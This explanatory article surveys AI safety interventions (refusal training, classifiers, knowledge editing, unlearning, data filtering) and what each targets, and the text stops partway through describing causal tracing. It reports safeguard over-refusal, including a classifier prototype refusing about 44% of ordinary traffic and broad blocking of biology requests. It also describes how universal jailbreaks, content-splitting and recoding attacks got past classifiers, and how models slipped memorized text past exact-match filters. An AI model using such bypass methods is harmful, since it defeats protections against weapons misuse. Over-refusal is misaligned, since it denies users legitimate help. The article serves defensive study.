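# What AI safety interventions target: strings, facts, concepts and capabilities

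## What each kind of safety intervention is told to target

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing, some of which contains things that developers would prefer a model not to pass on, such as private addresses or instructions for making weapons. Researchers and AI companies use five main approaches to keep models from passing these on. Refusal training gives a model examples of requests that it should decline. Classifiers, which are separate models or small readouts of the main one, flag harmful requests or answers so that the surrounding system can block them. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to replace one stated fact with another. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the effect of chosen data or knowledge. Data filtering leaves chosen text out of the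 training data.

Every intervention requires someone to specify what to block or remove, in a form that a training procedure or a filter can use. The kind of thing they specify is the unit of the intervention, which may be a string of text, a request, a fact, a concept or a whole capability.

Suppose people make a harmful substance, Q, from two ingredients, A and B. The string is one exact sentence that describes how to make Q. The request is a user's question about how to make Q, in any wording. The fact is the statement "Q is made from A and B", which has a subject, a relation and an object, and which many different strings can express. The concept is everything the model represents about Q, including its ingredients, its smell, its legal status and the history of its discovery. The capability is the ability to work out how to make substances like Q, including ones that nobody has yet described.

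These units do not nest neatly. A model with the capability might work out the fact even if it was not in the training data, and a model with no skill in chemistry can still repeat the fact.

### Where each method acts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. They then combine it with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters, to form the system that people use, which they keep updating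 after release.

Developers filter data before pretraining and train models to refuse during post-training. Knowledge editing and unlearning change the weights of an existing model. Developers add classifiers when they assemble the system, which leaves the main model's weights unchanged. If a company publishes those weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists this among the basic difficulties of making models with published weights safe.

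| Method | Where it acts | What its designers supply | Unit this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Post-training | Example requests, each with a refusal | Request |
| Classifier | The system around the model | A written policy, with requests or answers labeled under it | Request, or request together with answer |
| Knowledge editing | Weights of an existing model | A fact triple and a new object for it | Fact |
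| Unlearning | Weights of an existing model | A forget set (examples to remove) and usually a retain set (examples to leave intact) | String, fact, concept or capability, depending on the claim |
| Data filtering | Training data, before pretraining | A corpus, and a rule or classifier for choosing what to leave out | Capability, by way of documents |

The target of unlearning is the least settled. Whatever designers hope to remove, they always give the algorithm texts to work on. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a request to forget a person, a book or even a bias usually becomes a collection of sample texts about it. Unlearning benchmarks involve the same substitution. Among those listed in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), TOFU supplies profiles of fictitious authors and targets facts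 about them. WMDP supplies exam questions written by experts and treats the answers as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues point out that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about hazards, rather than harmful action itself.

### The examples and the intended target

The designers supply a set of examples, S. Their intended target, T, is everything they want removed or blocked, and it is nearly always larger than S. An intervention generalizes to the extent that it succeeds on the part of T outside S.

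For Q, the examples might be forty documents that describe how to make it. The intended target would include every rewording and translation of those documents, and every question whose answer reveals the recipe. An intervention can miss part of this target, or it can go too far and damage, for instance, what the model can say about ingredient A in cooking or medicine. A retain set marks where the target ends, but only in areas where someone thought to include an example.

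Researchers on knowledge editing met this problem early. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, defined the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. Their example is an edit that makes a model name Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Its scope includes rephrasings of the question, and also the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the office, even though the model has to infer that the answer is "false". Other inputs are similar to the edited one but fall outside the scope. For example, an edit about the type of an American warship, the USS *Lawrence*, should not affect the answer for the USS *Sumner*.

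Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. They trained the editor on many edits, each with sample inputs from inside and outside its scope, some generated automatically and some annotated by hand. This is sensible engineering, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to choosing the examples from which the editor learns where the boundary lies.

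For unlearning, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, put the same gap into formal terms. Let D be the training data and S the forget set, a part of D. Let S-full be all the examples in D that display the unwanted behavior or concept. Triantafillou and colleagues then separate two goals:

- *Untraining* aims at the model that would have resulted from training on D without S.
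- *Unlearning* aims at the model that would have resulted from training on D without S-full.

How far apart these goals lie depends on how much each example contributed to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorization score from earlier work. For a training example x, the score is

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, after training with x] − Pr[correct on x, after training without x].

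A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, because a model would call that cat a chair only if it had trained on the error. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of others. A related measure, cross-influence, is how much training on one example changes the model's answers on another.

Suppose 500 documents in the training data describe how to make Q, and the safety team has found 40 of them. A model trained without those 40 would still learn the recipe from the other 460. Each of the 40 may therefore have a memorization score near zero, and untraining them correctly means changing the model very little. Unlearning, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, would require a large change, because the result should match a model trained on none of the 500. An algorithm can therefore untrain this forget set perfectly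 and still fail completely at unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues note that algorithms built for untraining have failed badly when researchers gave them only part of the offending data.

Even S-full is narrower than the intended target, T. S-full consists of documents that were in the training data, whereas T also covers answers a model could piece together from documents on other subjects.

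### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three targets of unlearning. It approaches the subject from law and policy, where a court or regulator might one day order a company to make a model forget something.

*Observed information* is data that the model met explicitly in training, such as a sentence that gives Susan's phone number, or the number alone. *Latent information* never appeared in the training data, but people can extract it from the model because of patterns the model learned. For example, if one training document says a birthday party is at Susan's house and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia, the party's location is latent. *Higher-order concepts* are complex combinations of the two, such as "Spiderman", "justice" or the ability to reason mathematically. Bogen and colleagues concede that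 the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary, and they do not try to draw it.

The sentence that describes how Q is made is observed information. The fact that Q is made from A and B is observed if a document states it, and latent if a reader can only infer it from the documents. This scheme is coarser than a division into strings, facts, concepts and capabilities, because the concept of Q and the capability of making similar substances both count as higher-order concepts.

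Bogen and colleagues connect each kind of target to the methods that can be used on it. Removal takes something out of a model's weights, while suppression stops the model from outputting it. Nobody can find a sentence in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database, so removal in practice means training a new model without the data, or approximating the result. This works for observed information because people can find a document in a dataset before training begins. It can't directly target latent information or higher-order concepts, which have no single place in the data. For those targets, Bogen and colleagues see suppression as the only option, and it isn't guaranteed to work.

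They count most unlearning methods for language models as suppression, including methods that change the weights. An algorithm may alter millions of weights and still only make certain answers less likely.

Suppression and removal can't substitute for each other. Suppressed information may remain in the weights and may come out under other circumstances. A model may also still produce information that was removed from its training data, because it generalizes from the data that was kept. For example, a model trained on many phone numbers can generate a particular number that was never in its data. Developers also have to decide how much to remove. To remove "Spiderman" from an image generator, a company could drop every copyrighted picture of him it finds, but it would probably miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. If it instead dropped everything to do with comic books, spiders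 and the colors red and blue, it would lose far more than it intended.

An output filter that blocks Spiderman must be able to recognize him, so the system as a whole still contains information about Spiderman even if the generator has none. The same would be true of a classifier that guards against Q. This may be acceptable for a company that keeps the whole system on its own servers, but no classifier can support the claim that the system contains nothing about Q, which is stronger than the claim that the system will not talk about Q.

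### The retrained reference

How would anyone tell that removal had succeeded? The classical answer is to compare the altered model with a retrained reference, that is, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The comparison has to allow for chance, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data yield slightly different weights. The usual definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce, therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models,

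Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same must hold when the two models trade places. If ε and δ are both zero, the altered model is statistically identical to the retrained one. Larger values permit a larger gap.

The altered model has to lose only the extra knowledge that came from the forget set, so it need not fail on the forget set. If the retrained reference answers a question correctly because the answer also follows from the retained data, the altered model should answer it correctly too.

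For large language models, the reference model is mostly unobtainable. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons: the training data is too large, and outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. A developer can get the same result with less computation by splitting the data into parts, saving intermediate versions of the model during training, and restarting from a version not yet trained on the forget set. But the developer has to plan for this before training, so it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

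The forget set also becomes harder to identify as the target gets broader. For a string, it is the documents that contain the string. For a fact, Xu and colleagues warn that the contributing records may be unknown, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of them. The examples may not come from the training data, since researchers often work on models whose training data they have never seen. For a broad capability, there may be no suitable set. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model can learn from almost any picture, and they exclude such capabilities from their definition. The ability to work out how to make substances like Q may be similar, because if it comes from general chemistry, there is no natural collection of documents whose absence would define success.

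### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle calls the term "machine unlearning" overused, argue that researchers should keep the word for one thing only: making a model match, at least approximately, a reference retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They sort other work that goes by the name into classes according to its intent:

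- *Output likelihood suppression* lowers the probability of chosen answers.
- *Internal representation obfuscation* disturbs the model's internal activity on chosen inputs, so that its answers become unreliable.
- *Knowledge editing* overwrites one assertion with another.
- *Behavioral refusal* trains the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar.
- *Inference-time intervention* filters or steers the running system and leaves the weights alone.

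Yoon and colleagues accept that the classes overlap, and they consider the work valuable. They object that its goals come from a policy about what a model should say, and that a policy has to draw boundaries the training data cannot settle. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", the policy has to specify whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the target is Stephen King, it has to specify whether that includes his biography, his novels or the films others made from them. A rule against help with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. The fact about Q has a similarly unclear boundary, since a model that has unlearned it might still mention that shops must report anyone who buys A and B together, and a reader could draw the obvious conclusion.

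Yoon and colleagues also object that many evaluations count a missing answer as evidence of forgetting, so a model that refuses everything would do very well on them. The retrained reference is stricter in one respect. Suppose a company trained a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a competitor's model, and the model got better at mathematics in general as a result. Blocking the original problems would not satisfy Yoon and colleagues, because if a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, the altered model has to become worse too.

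The reference is more lenient in another respect, which makes it a poor fit for safety work. Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may still give the unwanted answer because the same information occurs elsewhere in the data. They reply that the model should then give that answer. This is reasonable when a person or publisher has withdrawn particular documents. For Q it would be a failure, because the developers care about the recipe, not which document taught it. Yoon and colleagues would agree that this goal goes beyond their definition, and would ask the developers to call it something else.

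Other publications from the same year use "unlearning" differently. Triantafillou and colleagues want to call the classical problem "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the version that generalizes beyond the forget set, which is close to the work that Yoon and colleagues would not call unlearning. Both groups judge success against a model that someone could in principle retrain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses no such reference and describes machine unlearning as a way to suppress capabilities in high-risk domains. Xu and colleagues keep the broad label but require separate evidence for deleting a record, suppressing a behavior, editing a fact and changing the weights to remove a target.

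Triantafillou and colleagues' proposal is closer to what a safety team wants because it targets the whole concept, but they acknowledge that nobody can usually list S-full. Yoon and colleagues' narrower definition can at least be checked in small experiments, where retraining is feasible. Yoon and colleagues would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, as long as each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and baseline. A team that deleted forty documents about Q would then compare its model with one retrained without them. A team that wanted to keep Q out of its model's answers would have to specify which answers count as failures.

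## The case for judging requests and answers: refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training and classifiers both start from a written policy on which requests to decline and which answers to block. They act on text that people can read, whether the request, the answer or both.

The best argument for judging requests and answers is that the designers need to know little about the model. They don't have to find where the weights store the recipe for Q, or every document the model learned it from. A chemist who has never trained a model can read the policy and object to a line, and the team can rewrite it. Testers can then send requests to the finished system and count the mistakes, without retraining a model for comparison. The approach also fits the harm, because a recipe in the weights helps someone who wants a chatbot's help making Q only if it appears in an answer they can read.

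### Exact-match filters

The simplest way to act on text is to compare a model's output with a list of forbidden strings. The list may be a blocklist of a few hundred words, or it may cover all of the training data. The filter guarantees that no string on the list will appear in an answer, which no trained classifier can guarantee.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter to test how much protection the guarantee provides. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the filter checks whether adding it would complete a run of n tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, the filter sets that token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another. The runs are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes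 reports a match where there is none but never misses a string it contains. For 800 gigabytes of training data, the Bloom filter took up 40.5 gigabytes when it held every run of ten tokens, and 1.6 gigabytes when it held only the runs that occurred more than once, which a model is most likely to have memorized. The designers still have to choose n, because the filter blocks common phrases if n is too small and lets memorized passages through if it is too large.

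By 2022 GitHub offered a filter of this kind in Copilot, its coding assistant, to block suggestions that shared roughly 150 characters with code from the training data. Ippolito and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt brought back the same code, slightly altered. Models also got past exact-match filters without help from the user. When the filter blocked the exact continuation, a model could write the same passage with a misspelling, different punctuation or a synonym, which a reader would hardly notice. Unfiltered models produced up to twice as many memorized passages when near-copies were counted along with exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues caution that their test for near-copies, a cutoff on a score for overlapping phrases, misses some near-copies and wrongly flags other passages.

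The filter worked as specified, but the specification was too narrow. If the filter contained every sentence in the forty documents about Q, it would block those sentences but still let the model explain the recipe in its own words. Developers needed something that responds to meaning in order to block it, and language models were the best candidates.

### Refusal training

Refusal training builds the judgment into the main model, so the system needs no separate filter. It usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies to a set of requests, including refusals where the policy calls for them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many more requests, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

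Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this for o1 and o3, two models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer:

1. Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of safe and unsafe replies.
2. A reasoning model receives the request, the specification and an instruction to consult it, and writes its reasoning and a reply.
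3. A second model, which also has the specification, discards examples with unsafe replies.
4. The developers train the model on the request, the reasoning and the reply, but leave the specification out. The model therefore learns to recall the policy without having it in front of it.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward if it refused when it should have and complied when it should have.

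*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a prompt for the second step. It instructs the model to cite relevant excerpts of the policy in its reasoning and to think of the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user".

The unit judged here is the request, or more exactly the intent its wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that ask for the same calculations about setting off fireworks material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. The o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

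It makes sense to judge intent. A pharmacist will discuss overdoses with a worried parent, but not with a customer who has just threatened someone. Yuan and colleagues also say that refusal training protects strongly against openly malicious requests. Its weakness is that a user who means harm can word a request innocently. In biology and cybersecurity, where a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, the people writing the refusal policy then have to choose between refusing many legitimate requests and allowing dangerous detail through.

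### Safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI switched from judging the intent behind the request to judging the harm in the answer. It used the new method, safe-completion training, in GPT-5. The method's supervised stage teaches three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail where the policy restricts the subject, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

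The reinforcement stage uses two scores between 0 and 1. Safety, s, is 1 for a reply that complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline case. Helpfulness, h, is high if the reply does what the user wanted or, failing that, if it serves the user's broader goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

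r = h × s.

Suppose a user wants to know how to make Q. With scores invented for illustration, four possible replies might fare like this:

| Reply | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The recipe with some steps left vague | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that explains the dangers and the law, and points to proper training | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

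The full recipe gets no reward under the product, however helpful it is, whereas a sum of the scores would give it 1, almost as much as the bare refusal. The product can still reward trading some safety for helpfulness, since the vague recipe gets more than the bare refusal. The model learns to avoid the vague recipe only because a better safe reply is available.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy depended on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled such a request. The new one depends on "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give someone curious about car thieves a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions. The model should still refuse a user who states an intent to do harm, even where the policy would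 otherwise allow the information.

Yuan and colleagues compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Each model wrote four replies to every prompt, and another reasoning model graded them. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, which may look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose, and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. GPT-5's safe replies were also more helpful than o3's.

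GPT-5 is stronger than o3 and differs from it in many other ways, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

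On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two small versions were equally safe, but GPT-5 was much safer than o3. Either GPT-5's advantage in biology came mostly from being a better model, or the method works well only with a strong model. Yuan and colleagues take their overall results to mean that the method works especially well with stronger models. GPT-5's unsafe replies in biology were also milder, with the grader rating 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

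The automatic grader judged safety by the same OpenAI policy that training had rewarded. As an independent check, human reviewers who had not seen the policy compared replies to prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of the comparisons and o3's in 32%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Even with safe-completions, the decision rests with the same model that the user is trying to persuade, but a separate classifier can overrule it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, because a novice could rely on one through every step of a long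 process.

The name comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists restricted and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. Listing what is permitted helps keep the classifier from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

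Sharma and colleagues used a language model with no safety training to turn these rules into training data. The model wrote requests in each category and answered them. The researchers then made more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and they had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless requests and answers, and fine-tuned language models to tell harmful text from harmless text.

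The resulting system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token the main model wrote, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it, without waiting for a final check. The developers trained the classifier to make these estimates by giving every prefix of a training answer the same label as the full answer.

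Sharma and colleagues offered testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. An estimated 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

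An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automatically generated test set, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The developers had kept these kinds of jailbreaks out of its training.

People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. The 0.38% was measured on the usable version, which had a constitution limited to chemical weapons and faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty program for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

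### Exchange classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the first-generation design further and found it vulnerable to attacks that split content and attacks that recode it. Both kinds can defeat a classifier that reads only one side of a conversation, but they also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science questions, but scored 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between those two scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

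They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the whole conversation as context. This took no special training because a classifier built to judge requests also worked on exchanges.

Paid testers again tried to get answers about weapons, this time to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure whenever one attack drew out more than five of the eight answers, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked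 on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Two failures are not many to base a conclusion on. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The exchange classifier is also a larger model than the one that used to check answers, so the comparison changed both the model's size and what it judged. Later results make the advantage more credible. Cunningham and colleagues then built two more systems that judge exchanges but use less compute. The three together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, though the questions and the payments to testers changed between tests.

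| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's headline claim is that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05% with the final one, but the 2025 figure was measured on different traffic and with a different main model. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the old design alongside the new ones, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the fall under equal conditions is about a third. The final system's larger improvement is that it uses less compute.

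The final system also closes the gap in the 2025 evidence, because testers attacked the same version that has the low refusal rate. They spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious failure and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. A bounty program can still miss attacks. The program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

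### The cascade and the probe

A cascade saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. A small classifier screens everything. Since its alarms lead to a second look and not to a refusal, the developers can set it to raise many of them. Let the large classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is

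1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this. Any large further saving therefore had to come from a cheaper first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues found one in numbers that the main model computes anyway. At each token, the model produces internal activity, a long list of numbers that it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

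z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the model's activity at token t, taken from all its layers, and w and b are learned during training. A higher z_t means the probe rates the exchange as more likely to be harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token.

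In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the large classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. For the exchanges passed on, the system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the large classifier.

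A probe targets exchanges rather than concepts because its labels come from text, even though it reads the model's internal activity and its weights w pick out a direction in that activity. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 read each training exchange and estimated how harmful it was, and the training algorithm adjusted w until the probe gave similar estimates. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. Nobody had to define harmfulness in terms of the model's activity, or check that w corresponds to any single concept. The labels sort exchanges by the constitution's categories, so if the constitution leaves out some kind of harm, the labels leave it out too, and nothing in the training makes the probe respond to it.

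Each of these labels covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then add almost nothing to the training loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and still learn from what follows. Confident false alarms are weighted heavily, which is appropriate when a single alarm can stop an answer.

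Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activity than over its text. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks that were not meant to fool a probe. On these exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two shared fewer mistakes than a pair of text classifiers did, and they did better together than either did alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

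### Writing, changing and checking the policy

How quickly a team can change what such a system blocks depends on how the classifier gets the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier "never actually sees" the policy. It has to infer what the policy prohibits from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take the policy as input along with the text to classify. A developer can therefore edit a sentence in the policy, and the change applies to the next piece of text.

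Other developers have adopted the idea. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a small open model that accepts a custom policy and can list the categories a text violates. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers gave the safety model Shieldstral the full text of the social network Bluesky's policy and had it check each post against ten labels, one at a time.

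OpenAI acknowledges that this flexible approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and counted as correct only if it got every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of the texts, slightly more than the reasoning version of GPT-5. Reading a policy afresh each time is also slow and can take a lot of computing. In some of its launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

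Updating trained classifiers takes weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, ready by the end of June, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards.

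Fable 5 had also launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the fix, which took several weeks. The team rewrote the constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it exempts, collected comments from experts, generated new training data, and retrained and checked the classifier. When this classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. The rewrite cut these transfers for biology requests by about 85%, though requests from professional researchers still trigger them.

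People outside the company can examine a written policy too. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sorts uses into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding software flaws counts as low-risk if other widely available models can also find them, and high-risk if those models would miss them. The classifiers block many low-risk requests, and some benign ones, as a safety margin. A security researcher who thinks a line is in the wrong place can point to it and argue for moving it.

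A policy that people can read may still be vague. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, test for this by giving the same definition and conversation to language models from different companies and treating any disagreement as a sign that the definition has a gap. A person then decides how the definition should settle the case. Their definition of harassment grew to more than 300 lines. With paragraph-long definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. With the full definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

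The long definitions suit models better than people. Berlin and Swanda gave the full definition of nonviolent crime to three human annotators, who disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. Models can agree on a wrong label, but Berlin and Swanda also found that the models' labels were closer to expert judgments under the full definitions than under shorter ones. They score intent and content separately, so that a deployed system can act on either. The two scores can differ, for example when a user with bad intentions gets a harmless answer or an innocent request brings up harmful material from a document.

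A classifier also has to run on a conversation to protect it, even if the classifier and its policy are sound. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover every user request and everything the model reads, including files and search results. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an eleven-month lapse in which the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover conversations with its contractors.

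Anthropic, which has published most of this evidence, still treats the problem as unsolved. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with them, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

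## The case for removing single facts: knowledge editing and unlearning

Refusals and classifiers can leave the recipe for Q in the model's weights. Knowledge editing and unlearning change those weights, and a single fact is the smallest thing they can target by meaning rather than by wording.

The first argument for removing single facts is that a team can specify the target precisely. The team can write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Q, is made from, A and B), which leaves far less to argue about than a policy on dangerous chemistry. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark drawn from two public databases of facts, defines its task as removing one triple while preserving the model's answers about unrelated facts in the triple's neighborhood.

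Evaluators can also turn a triple directly into a test. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) turns each fact into two questions that have the same answer and differ only in how they identify the subject. Evaluators can ask these questions before and after the change and compare the answers with the triple's object, without judging how harmful a reply is.

Much of what people want removed is already a single fact about a person, such as a phone number, a former address or an outdated job title. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) describes 60 real people partly through triples for facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. Someone who wants her date of birth removed from a chatbot may not mind it keeping her occupation, and a method that works on single facts can in principle remove one and leave the other.

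### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Language models process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which of these parts recall facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

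1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal activity.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one piece of the recorded activity. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that piece matters for recalling the fact.

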